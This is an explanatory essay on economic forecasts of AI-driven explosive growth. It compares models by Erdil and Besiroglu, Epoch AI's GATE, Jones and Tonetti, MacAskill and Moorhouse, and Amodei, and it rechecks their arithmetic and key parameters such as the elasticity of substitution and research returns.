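Erdil and Besiroglu list three drivers of explosive growth: the rapid increase in machine workers, the increasing returns from research, and the gain in the level of output that their toy model of partial automation predicts. They also consider nine counterarguments and judge how likely each is to block explosive growth by itself.

| Counterargument | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
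|---|---|
| Regulation of AI | 10–33% |
| Inputs such as land and energy run short | 10–33% |
| Automation is slow | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to deploy widely | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services made by people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physical limits | 1–10% |

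No single row looks decisive, but together they lower the chance of explosive growth considerably. If each of the first five has a 20% chance of blocking it, each of the last four has a 5% chance, and all nine are independent, the chance that none of them does so is only 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu put explosive growth at "about as likely as not" if AI arrives that can do most or all tasks, and they call anything below 20% unreasonably low. They go above 27% because, they argue, the obstacles are correlated. If AI workers are very good at solving problems, they will help to get around several obstacles at once.

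That seems reasonable, but it means the headline probability depends largely on a judgement about correlation that they don't quantify. The headline figure is compatible with their 50% probability that automation and explosive growth both happen this century, because "about as likely as not" covers 33% to 66% and they think such AI will probably arrive.

### Regulation

Of the nine counterarguments, regulation depends least on technology. The economist Benjamin Jones and Ben Garfinkel raised it in their comments on Davidson's report. Governments could restrict the largest training runs, which need big, visible data centres. They could also bar AI from courtrooms or hospitals unless a person supervises it, or interpret copyright law so strictly that developers run short of training data.

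Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold for decades across the whole world, because the economic gains from AI would be enormous and governments would fear falling behind their rivals. Enforcement would also need more and more surveillance, since training takes less computing as algorithms improve. They cite estimates that the computing needed for a given result in computer vision halves every nine to 16 months. As a historical example, they give England's ban on exporting textile machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s until the government gave up in the 1840s.

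The English ban is a poor comparison for some of these rules, because it tried to keep machines away from foreigners. A government that requires human doctors to sign prescriptions is restricting its own hospitals, which it already inspects, and doesn't need to track computers. Such rules would have to cover much of the world economy for a long time to keep growth near 3%, though keeping it below 30% would take far less. In a growth model, reserving a job for people has the same effect as machines being unable to do it, so its impact on growth depends on how much the rest of the economy relies on that job.

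### Putting dates on the models

Trammell and Korinek, drawing partly on Hanson's 2001 paper, give an argument from growth theory that full automation will happen eventually. Wages rise with technology, so if a machine that can do all human work is possible at any fixed price, wages will eventually rise enough to make it worth buying. The argument doesn't predict when this will happen, because that requires a model of how AI improves.

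*GATE* (2025), an Epoch AI paper by Erdil, Besiroglu and others, simulates an economy in which investment pays for computing power and for research into better chips and algorithms. More computing power lets AI do a larger fraction of human tasks and run more copies of itself on each. This raises output, some of which is reinvested in AI. A single imaginary planner, with perfect foresight in the basic version, chooses all the investment to give people the best consumption over time.

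With the default settings, growth accelerates well before full automation. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and that exceeding 30% a year requires automating roughly 50–70% of them. The default path has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, a figure the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* criticized. The IMF expected 3.1% for 2026, so the 2027 date is almost certainly wrong.

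Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* concedes that some of GATE's predictions are unrealistic. At the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, which no real group of investors has done. Real investors don't know how much computing full automation needs. An optional version of GATE lets the planner be uncertain about this and learn from events, which makes investment more gradual.

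Three parameters strongly affect the timing: the total computing needed to automate everything, the gap between that total and the amount at which AI starts to automate a noticeable share of work, and the cost of expanding chip production quickly. Widening the gap can turn a sudden takeoff into one that lasts decades. How far output can rise before machines take over the last tasks depends on a fourth parameter, which measures how easily automated work makes up for a shortage of human work. Researchers have little evidence about any of these parameters.

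GATE's omissions also bias its results in different directions. It has no technological progress outside AI, which makes its growth rates too low. It assumes that AI can do physical work without robots and that training data never runs short, which makes growth too fast or too early. It also leaves out regulation, and the blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that by ignoring legal and social friction, Epoch AI skipped the most interesting question, which is what to expect if there is no sudden takeoff. GATE is more useful for seeing which assumptions produce a fast transition than for forecasting when one will happen.

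A more recent model includes neither full automation nor robots. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the US economy only to 2030. They assume that AI takes over only cognitive work and that the economy can't add capital quickly. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and output grows 15% a year. The difference comes from their assumptions about how much work AI takes over, how widely firms use it and how much it improves each task, which they chose to span the range of published predictions. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

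Trammell and Korinek looked for early signs in the data and found few. Machines still complement workers more than they replace them, growth isn't rising, and information technology isn't taking over the capital stock. An update to 2025 didn't change these conclusions. But they add that if AI first automates its own development, there might be very little warning in the economic statistics. Predicting when any of these growth rates would occur therefore requires forecasts of AI itself.

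## What happens when some tasks still need people

Models that predict growth of 18% to 40% a year assume that machines can do everything. If people still have to do some of the work, growth depends on how much of it is left and how easily the economy can substitute other work for it. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution. Disagreement about its value, and about how long people will keep any tasks, explains much of the gap between cautious and explosive forecasts.

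### Essential tasks

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input or task can replace another. Suppose one input gets 1% cheaper relative to another. If buyers then use 2% more of it relative to the other, σ is 2, and the cheaper input takes a larger share of their spending. If they use only 0.5% more, σ is 0.5, and its share falls. When σ is 1, the shares stay the same, as in the earlier production function *Y* = *A* *K*^0.3 *L*^0.7.

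Models of automation apply the same idea to tasks. Total output *Y* depends on the amount of each task that the economy completes, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on:

$$Y = \left( \alpha_1 Y_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \alpha_2 Y_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \dots \right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The αs weight each task by its importance. With two equally important tasks and one unit of each, output is 1. If σ is 2 and machines raise the first task to a million units, output rises to about 250,000. If σ is 0.5, the same increase raises output to just under 2, and no amount of the first task can raise it past 2.

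When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and those that are hard to automate are weak links that limit total output. Michael Kremer, the economist behind the population feedback loop, built an early version of this idea in 1993. As Conversable Economist recounts, he drew partly on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after cold weather made its rubber O-ring seals brittle. Charles Jones's favourite example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* is the desktop computer. It has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

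Weak links exist inside jobs too. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more. In his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones attributes this to the other tasks radiologists do, since automating three quarters of someone's tasks can raise the value of the last quarter.

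### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links also explain how a very productive industry can stop adding much to growth. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when it was written, while factories need fewer workers each year to make the same output. Musicians' pay has to rise too, or they would leave for better-paid work, so concerts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. People who still want concerts then spend a growing share of their income on a part of the economy where productivity isn't rising. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

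Suppose half of all spending goes to an industry whose productivity rises 10% a year, the other half goes to one whose productivity rises 0.5% a year, and σ is 0.5. Productivity growth in the whole economy is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending, so it starts at about 5.3% a year. As the first industry's products get cheaper, its share of spending shrinks. Growth falls to about 3.2% after twenty years and 1.3% after fifty, although neither industry has slowed down.

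In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones (who commented on Davidson's report) and Charles Jones applied this to AI. They treated AI as the next stage of the automation that began with textile looms and steam engines. They argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

This could explain why 150 years of automation have not raised American growth. Giving machines more tasks increases the share of income that goes to capital, while improving the machines makes their work cheaper and reduces that share. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu later showed that the two forces can balance, with steady growth and people still doing much of the work. Aghion and his co-authors allowed that growth could explode if AI took over every task in both production and research, but in their framework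 automating nearly every task would have a much smaller effect.

### If part of the economy became infinitely productive

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, calculate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) how much total output would rise if machines could do some tasks, but not all, in unlimited amounts.

When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ in the production function is negative. An infinite amount of a task therefore adds zero to the sum inside the brackets. The task no longer holds anything back, and output depends only on the others. If *s* is the share of income that went to the automated tasks beforehand, output rises by the factor

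$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The table shows the percentage rise in output for different values of σ. Jones and Tonetti put software at 2% of the economy and cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, at a third. Labour receives two thirds of income, and they count half of that as cognitive work.

| σ | Software (2%) | Cognitive work, if a third | Cognitive work, if half |
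|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

The 19% level gain in the Conversable Economist post corresponds to the top right corner, with half of the economy and a σ of 0.2. In March, Jones and Tonetti chose a third of the economy and a σ of 0.3, which also gives 19%, though they print 18%.

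If cognitive work is a third of the economy, the output gain is 14% with a σ of 0.25, 50% with 0.5, and 238% with 0.75. Spread over twenty years on top of 3% baseline growth, these gains would multiply the growth rate by about 1.2, 1.7 and 3.2 before it returned to the baseline. Uncertainty about σ matters more as machines do more of the work. If they did 95% of the economy's work in unlimited amounts, output would rise 3.6-fold with a σ of 0.3, 20-fold with 0.5, and 8,000-fold with 0.75.

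The formula leaves out what happens to the people whose work the machines take over. It holds everything else fixed, so in effect the programmers and accountants stop working. Suppose instead that they move to the remaining jobs and do them as well as the people already there. Since cognitive workers earn half of all wages, this would double the labour available for everything else. Output would then rise 39% rather than 14% at a σ of 0.25, and 100% rather than 50% at a σ of 0.5. If investors then added machinery until there was as much of it per unit of output as before, the gains would reach 152% and 300%.

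By the same reasoning, automating nine tenths of all tasks gives a hundredfold gain when σ is 0.5, the same as in Erdil and Besiroglu's toy model. The formula gives a tenfold gain, and moving the whole workforce into the remaining tenth of the tasks multiplies that by ten.

Programmers need years to become decent electricians or nurses, and some never will. The formula probably describes the first few years after such a breakthrough fairly well but seriously underestimates the eventual size of the economy.

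### What economists know about σ

Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly. Economists have mostly estimated a related number, the elasticity between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite Sebastian Gechert and colleagues' review of many estimates, which arrives at an average of 0.3, and two more recent papers with values of 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7.

They treat estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as an upper limit for σ. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them for the jobs machines already do and also give machines new jobs. The estimates include both responses, while σ describes only how well more of one task makes up for less of another. This is a good argument that σ is well below 1, but it doesn't narrow the range much further. An upper limit of 0.7 would still allow a gain of 158% from automating a third of the economy.

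Their other evidence is the share of income that businesses pay for computing. If σ were above 1, that share should have risen as the price of computing collapsed. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This is what a low σ predicts, and the period includes the spread of the internet and the smartphone.

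These estimates may not hold for AI. They come from ordinary changes in prices and quantities, a few per cent a year, but the formula extends them to infinite amounts of a task. σ may not stay constant over that range. Economists assume it does largely because that keeps the mathematics simple.

The machines in the historical data needed people to operate them, choose their work and deal with the results. A machine that can do the whole job is closer to an extra worker than to an extra tool, so we can't learn much about it from estimates of how well tools replace workers.

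People also find ways around weak links. Baumol's quartet still takes four players, but recordings let millions of people hear one performance, so most listening doesn't require a live concert. Jones and Tonetti would describe a recording as a new procedure for an old task, which is hard to distinguish from a higher σ in the data. But the last tasks left to people may be the hardest to work around, such as caring for a frightened patient. In that case, σ would fall as automation went on, and estimates based on past data would be too high.

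### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the same production function to explain American growth since 1950. Each task can use either machines or people, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Total factor productivity (TFP) then grows for two reasons:

$$\text{TFP growth} = \text{baseline improvement} + s_K \times \text{machines' lead}$$

The baseline improvement covers people getting better at their tasks, plus anything that raises productivity everywhere. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people, and *s*_K is the share of income that goes to capital.

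Switching a task from a person to a machine adds nothing to growth by itself, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The benefit comes afterwards, as the machine improves every year, while the worker mostly would not have improved. Jones and Tonetti suggest comparing how well a 1950 graduate and a graduate today could invert matrices or write essays without a computer, and today's graduate is probably not much better.

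To separate the two parts, they needed to know the share of tasks machines did in each decade, which no statistical agency records. They asked Deep Research, OpenAI's research tool, to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. For private businesses as a whole, the share of tasks that machines did rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

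They also assumed that the tasks firms automate have higher labour costs, on average, than other tasks. They defended this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as calculation, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

With these scores and a σ of 0.3, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and the baseline improvement was at most −0.1% a year, so the spread of fast-improving machines accounts for practically all of the 1.2% annual TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti then calculated that if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. The old machine tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income in 2023 would have been nearly zero instead of the actual 42%, and the remaining tasks would have limited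 growth.

The results depend a lot on the inputs. With a σ of 0.1 the lost share of growth is 57%, and with 0.5 it is 134%, which would mean that technology went backwards. The bigger problem is that the automation scores are very uncertain. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum for the machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The lead could still be large, but the method would no longer show it. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the main "weak link" in their results.

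### Two simulated futures

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to their model. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas. These ideas improve machines a lot and people a little, and better machines take over more tasks and raise output. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so weak links slow it down too.

The simulation has two settings. In one, AI continues the pattern of the whole private economy since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 percentage points.

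If AI continues past patterns, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, a growth multiplier of 1.25. The 2075 date comes from the introduction to the paper's March version, but the chart of the simulation seems to show growth reaching 2.5% around 2060. If all machines improve like computers, growth passes 6% by 2030, nears 10% by 2040, and becomes infinite around 2060.

Each setting has three possible endings. Machines may eventually do every task, people may always keep about 3% of them, or the human share may shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. If people keep 3%, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slower simulation, the three paths are almost identical for 75 years. So even if the model were exactly right, we couldn't tell from the next few decades of growth which ending to expect.

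The figures have changed as the work has progressed. The January figures here include those from Jones's February slides, and the latest are from his May 2026 slides.

| | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patterns: growth around 2060 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Past patterns: income in 2060, compared with steady growth | +19% | +13% | +15% |
| All machines like computers: growth in 2040 | not included | 9.6% | 13.0% |

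The slow simulation has been fairly stable, partly because the January version started from a lower growth rate. But in that version machines improved at least 5 points faster than people, and automation accounted for essentially all past TFP growth. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a February talk in which weak links delayed explosive growth by about 75 years and full automation took income to infinity in roughly two centuries. The fast simulation, which was added after January, has changed more. Its growth rate for 2040 rose by a third between March and May.

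The fast simulation also already overestimates growth. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year in the March version and 4.7% in the May version, while output in private US businesses outside farming grew 2.6% in 2025. Starting the simulation in a later year could fix this, but it would also push back the dates of its results. Jones presents the two settings as extremes and expects the real future to fall somewhere in between. He also expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

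### The condition for an explosion

In the in-between case, where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, whether growth explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. A 1% rise in total output funds more research, which improves machines and automates more tasks, and this eventually raises output per person by Φ%. If Φ is below 1, each round of this loop raises output by less than the one before, and growth settles at a steady rate. If Φ is above 1, each round raises output by more, and growth explodes.

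They show that Φ is roughly

$$\Phi \approx \frac{h + \dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g}$$

where *h* is the rate at which people improve at their tasks (0.5% a year), *x* is the share of human tasks that machines take over each year, and *g* is the initial growth rate of total output (3%). With *x* at 1.7%, the economy-wide figure, Φ comes out close to 1, and the full calibration gives 0.95. With *x* at about 4%, as in the computer industry, it is about 2.

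With a Φ of 0.95, the long-run growth rate of income per person is Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth. If the population grows 1% a year, this is 19% a year, nearly ten times the 2% baseline. The economy takes a very long time to reach that rate, so growth in the "business as usual" simulation is slow for decades, but in theory it ends up about as fast as in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy.

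This result is also close to the threshold for explosive growth. With the other inputs unchanged, a σ of 0.5 in the rough formula gives a Φ of 1.3, and growth explodes even if AI only continues past patterns. A σ of 0.2 gives a Φ of 0.88 and long-run growth of about 7%. The finding that weak links prevent explosive growth therefore depends heavily on σ, the same uncertain number that the simple formula depends on.

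When Φ is above 1, the explosion happens after a finite time, which in a simplified version of the model is 1 / ((Φ − 1) × the current growth rate). This is the same expression as for Roodman's curve, with Φ − 1 in place of his *B*. For the computer setting it gives 23 years. In the full simulation the explosion takes about 40 years, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the extra time to the weak links that the economy has to automate first.

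### How fast the human tasks could disappear

Peter McCluskey, on his blog Bayesian Investor, accepts most of this framework and still expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He argues that σ matters only while the weak links are human labour. If AI and robots can do every task that growth requires, a low σ among those tasks doesn't make human labour a limit again, and the remaining limits are things like energy. He thinks Jones's model would produce his forecast if it used his assumptions.

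McCluskey is right about the logic, since full automation also produces a growth explosion in Jones and Tonetti's model, but his forecast requires human tasks to disappear very quickly. Jones and Tonetti list some that they expect people to keep doing for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate deal, and playing professional sport. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these the economy needs in order to grow. To take over 95% of the remaining tasks between 2026 and 2030, machines would have to take over more than half of what was left each year. The historical rate is 1.7% a year, and even in the computer industry it was 4.2%.

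McCluskey replies that the historical rate describes machines that could each do only one thing. He says this changed about a decade ago, when AI systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others, and he points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023. He cites a graph by the research group METR showing a steep rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The graph is decent evidence about cognitive work, but his extension of it to physical work rests on early results in robot dexterity and on his judgement that the remaining problems are ordinary engineering. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which still hasn't replaced most drivers more than twenty years after a 2005 US government competition for driverless vehicles.

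McCluskey also reports that the version of the paper he read in July uses a σ of 0.2, down from 0.3 in March, and that growth in its fast simulation is 13% in 2040. A lower σ should slow growth, so other inputs presumably changed too.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model's structure, working from the January version. In the model, every new idea improves machines at all tasks at once. Dominic Coey argues that companies would instead aim their research at the bottleneck tasks, because that is where the money is. This is a serious point, but the incentive isn't new. Labour has taken about two thirds of American income since 1950, so replacing it would have been very profitable throughout that period, and the 1.7% a year is what resulted. Coey's objection holds only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to automate than they used to be, not just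 more profitable to automate.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) suggests how that could happen, using a different model in which machines learn a task from data that the economy generates by doing it. When tasks are complements, the economy has to keep doing plenty of the lagging ones, which generates the data machines need to eventually learn them. A low σ, which holds back growth in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, therefore helps to complete automation in this model.

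Farboodi and colleagues find that the human share of tasks shrinks slowly, leaving a long tail of tasks that people do because they are still cheaper than machines. Once they let the economy accumulate capital, growth still explodes at a finite date, even when tasks are strongly complementary. The result shows that weak links don't rule out explosive growth in theory, but it doesn't establish when such growth would happen.

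Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third kind of input, which investors can multiply as they do machines. He thinks AI is already becoming such an input in software engineering. Digital workers would relieve the main drag on growth in the simulations, the slow improvement of human labour, but only for the tasks they can do. Jones and Tonetti's formula already assumes infinite productivity for those tasks, so adding digital workers would change how soon the gains from cognitive work arrive more than how large they are, unless digital workers also speed up the automation of physical work.

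That last possibility depends on research. Jones and Tonetti use past data to set the numbers that govern how research spending turns into ideas, and Coey doubts that those numbers would still hold with AI. AI may help scientists find and recombine earlier work and choose better experiments, so that the same spending produces more ideas. If it does, the loop in their model would run faster than anything in the historical record, including the computer industry. Coey supports this with anecdotes but gives no estimate, and he concedes that extending the model is much harder than suggesting extensions.

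## From more research to faster technology

Coey's doubt is about the formula for how much progress a given amount of research produces. Any forecast that AI will speed up technology by speeding up research needs such a formula. The best-known multiplier in this debate, "a century in a decade", comes from putting a few numbers into one. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse did the calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, mostly in the footnotes, and it is fairly easy to check.

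### The idea production function

Economists call a rule of this kind an idea production function. MacAskill and Moorhouse use

$$g = a \, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

where *g* is the growth rate of technology and *A* is its level, measured by total factor productivity (TFP). *S* is research effort, the total research work done by people and AI, counted in human-researcher equivalents. The constant *a* only sets the units. The two exponents stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

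The exponent λ accounts for the fact that people who do research at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ to 0.75, so doubling research effort raises the growth rate by 68%, and a hundredfold increase raises it about 32-fold.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, an effect called "fishing out". With β set to 2.4, the same research effort produces less than a fifth as much growth once technology has doubled.

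Growth is steady only if rising effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty. Technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Human research effort has grown by about 4% a year, so with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, technology grows by about 1.25% a year, which is the baseline for the century in the slogan. This baseline assumes that the human research workforce keeps growing at 4%, which Davidson's argument about stagnation makes doubtful.

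The values come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the work behind the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu used for research. In every industry, product and firm the paper covered, research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the whole economy, research effort grew 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, but technological progress did not speed up.

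Historical data can pin down the ratio of λ to β fairly well, because it equals the growth of technology divided by the growth of research effort. They are much less useful for estimating λ and β separately. In their 2018 slides, Bloom and colleagues mostly assume no crowding (λ = 1), which makes β 3.1, and the 0.75 appears only in an appendix table. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent crowding to a decline in the average ability of researchers as the profession grew. Copies of an AI system wouldn't decline in that way, so λ could be closer to 1 for them.

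### Fitting a century into ten years

To make technology grow ten times faster, *S*^0.75 has to rise tenfold, so research effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. This raises growth to 12.5% a year, but only for a moment, because ideas now get harder to find ten times as fast as before. To sustain that growth, effort also has to grow ten times as fast, at 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years, that multiplies effort by another 29, to about 620 times its original level (21.5 × 29).

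That is the source of the claim that a century of progress in a decade needs about 600 times more research effort. The figure is slightly low, because 40% compounded once a year falls a little short of what the formula requires, so a 620-fold rise along this path gives only about 90 years of progress. The full century takes a rise of about 1,200-fold if effort jumps at the start of the decade, or about 2,700-fold if it climbs steadily. MacAskill and Moorhouse later use 1,000. These corrections matter little compared with the amount of research they expect AI to supply.

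### How much research AI could supply

The decade they consider begins when AI does as much research as people do, which they call parity. The question is then how fast AI's contribution grows.

Writing in early 2025, they estimated that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and that the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these would let the number of AI researchers of a fixed ability grow 25-fold a year. (Growth of 2,400% a year is 600 times the 4% of human researchers, so the paper also contains a claim that AI effort is growing "600 times faster". It has nothing to do with the 600-fold rise above.)

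In the conservative case, training runs have stopped getting bigger, and AI does not start improving itself in a self-sustaining loop. Better algorithms still let the same computing power run 2.5 times as many AI researchers each year, and computing power doubles annually. Research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the formula to estimate that technology improves 50-fold, which is more than 300 years of normal progress. Solving the formula for effort that grows smoothly gives a 33-fold improvement, or about 280 years. About 80 years' worth of that progress would come in the first five years and about 200 in the last five.

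Their figures for the conservative case are inconsistent. The table shows a ten-million-fold rise, but a few pages later the text gives a ten-billion-fold rise for what appears to be the same case. The closing pages mention a millionfold rise if AI progress slows to half its rate. All three figures remain in the web version on the site of Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse's research group, though some other claims there are softer. The version they posted in June 2025 called parity with the best human researchers fairly likely "within the coming years", while the web version has "within the coming decade or two". The web version also adds that the returns to simply making training runs larger may be diminishing faster than before.

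The supply estimate's arithmetic is sounder than its assumption that every gain in efficiency is an equal gain in the number of researchers. By the reasoning in one of the paper's footnotes, halving the compute needed to run a model takes four times the effective training compute, not twice. If that applies to the algorithmic gains in the conservative case, the estimated rise shrinks from ten-million-fold to a hundred-thousand-fold, which still gives about 175 years of progress.

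MacAskill and Moorhouse think their count is too low, because developers could use the same gains to make models smarter, and a smarter researcher may be worth many ordinary ones. Their example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move. The example supports their point, but it also suggests that ten million extra copies of a researcher might add little if they are no better than the first.

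### What ten million researchers per researcher would do

Bloom and colleagues' data cover a roughly 20-fold rise in research effort since 1930, and the forecast extends the same curve to a ten-million-fold rise. Nobody knows whether λ stays at 0.75 over such a range. In a footnote prompted by the economist Philip Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens if it doesn't.

Researchers may first take on work that many people can do at once. As their numbers grow, they run out of such work and are left with steps that must be done in sequence, such as waiting for one experiment to finish before starting the next. The footnote represents this by making growth increase with the logarithm of research effort, so each doubling of effort adds the same number of percentage points to growth. It scales the formula so that a small increase in effort from today's level has the same effect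 as in the original formula. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then brings technology growth to 19.6% a year, about 13 times the footnote's 1.5% baseline.

Growth would reach 19.6% only at the end of the decade, once effort has risen ten-million-fold. It would climb there in a straight line from 1.5%, so the decade would contain about 70 years of progress. The logarithmic version also leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Including that effect with β at 2.4 cuts the total to about 38 years. A β refitted to suit the logarithm would be nearer 1.1 and would give about 50. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this version the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear".

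Laboratories are the other difficulty. Research needs physical work and equipment as well as thought, and AI adds mainly thought. In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort in two:

$$S = C^{0.7} P^{0.3}$$

*C* is cognitive work, and *P* is physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 is roughly the share of American research spending that goes to labour. If *P* doesn't grow, the initial jump in cognitive work has to be 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and its growth afterwards has to be 43% faster. They round this up to an extra factor of ten, which brings the total required to 10,000-fold. Their conservative case is still a thousand times above what is needed.

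This formula has the same form as the production function *Y* = *A* *K*^0.3 *L*^0.7, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If the elasticity were 0.5, unlimited thinking in today's laboratories would raise effective research effort only 3.3-fold and the growth of technology about 2.5-fold. Ten years would then produce about 18 years' worth of progress, however many AI researchers there were.

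The table shows how many years' worth of normal progress would occur in the decade after parity in each case, for both of the paper's conservative figures.

| Assumption | Effort rises ten-million-fold | Effort rises ten-billion-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 280 | 440 |
| No crowding (λ = 1, β = 3.2) | 310 | 470 |
| More crowding (λ = 0.5, β = 1.6) | 220 | 370 |
| Laboratories fixed, elasticity 1 | 170 | 280 |
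| Logarithmic returns, ideas no harder to find | 70 | 96 |
| Logarithmic returns, ideas harder to find (β = 2.4) | 38 | 45 |
| Laboratories fixed, elasticity 0.5 | 18 | 18 |

The results depend mostly on whether extra thinking still helps at all when there is vastly more of it than of everything else. The exact value of λ, which economists dispute, barely matters. The thousandfold discrepancy in the supply of AI research also barely matters, except in the fifth row, where the larger figure brings the total close to a century.

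The last row is too pessimistic in assuming that laboratories would stay as they are. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if physical work were holding back many good ideas, investors would build more laboratories, people would move into laboratory work under the direction of AI scientists, and robots would follow later. AI could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing each experiment, get more out of old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. These are plausible reasons to expect *P* to grow or to be used more productively, but the paper doesn't estimate by how much.

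They also argue that no single slow field can hold back the average. They think mathematics, computer science and computational biology could together supply a century's worth of progress, even with none in medicine or particle physics. This argument is much weaker, at least if progress is measured by TFP, because Baumol's cost disease can shrink the fast-improving fields' share of the economy. They acknowledge this in a footnote.

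### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar multiplier without a formula. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that AI will compress the next 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5–10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". The 5–10 years begin once there is what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Millions of copies, which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would run at 10 to 100 times human speed and could direct laboratory work through a computer.

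Amodei asks what would limit such a country. In economics, the marginal return to labour or capital is how much one more unit adds when everything else stays the same. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. Amodei proposes asking how much more intelligence would add, and lists what could limit the gains: the speed of the physical world, a lack of data, problems that are inherently unpredictable, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, already have more theories than their accelerators can test.

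In biology, he thinks the returns to intelligence are high. He estimates that major discoveries, usually new ways of measuring or altering living things, come about once a year and together drive more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come much earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Because most such discoveries don't depend on one another, many teams could pursue them at once. He concludes that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often.

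Ten times the discoveries would bring ten times the progress only if the rest of biology follows from them, which he says it mostly does. If the other half of progress continued at its old pace, the overall speedup would be closer to 5.5 times.

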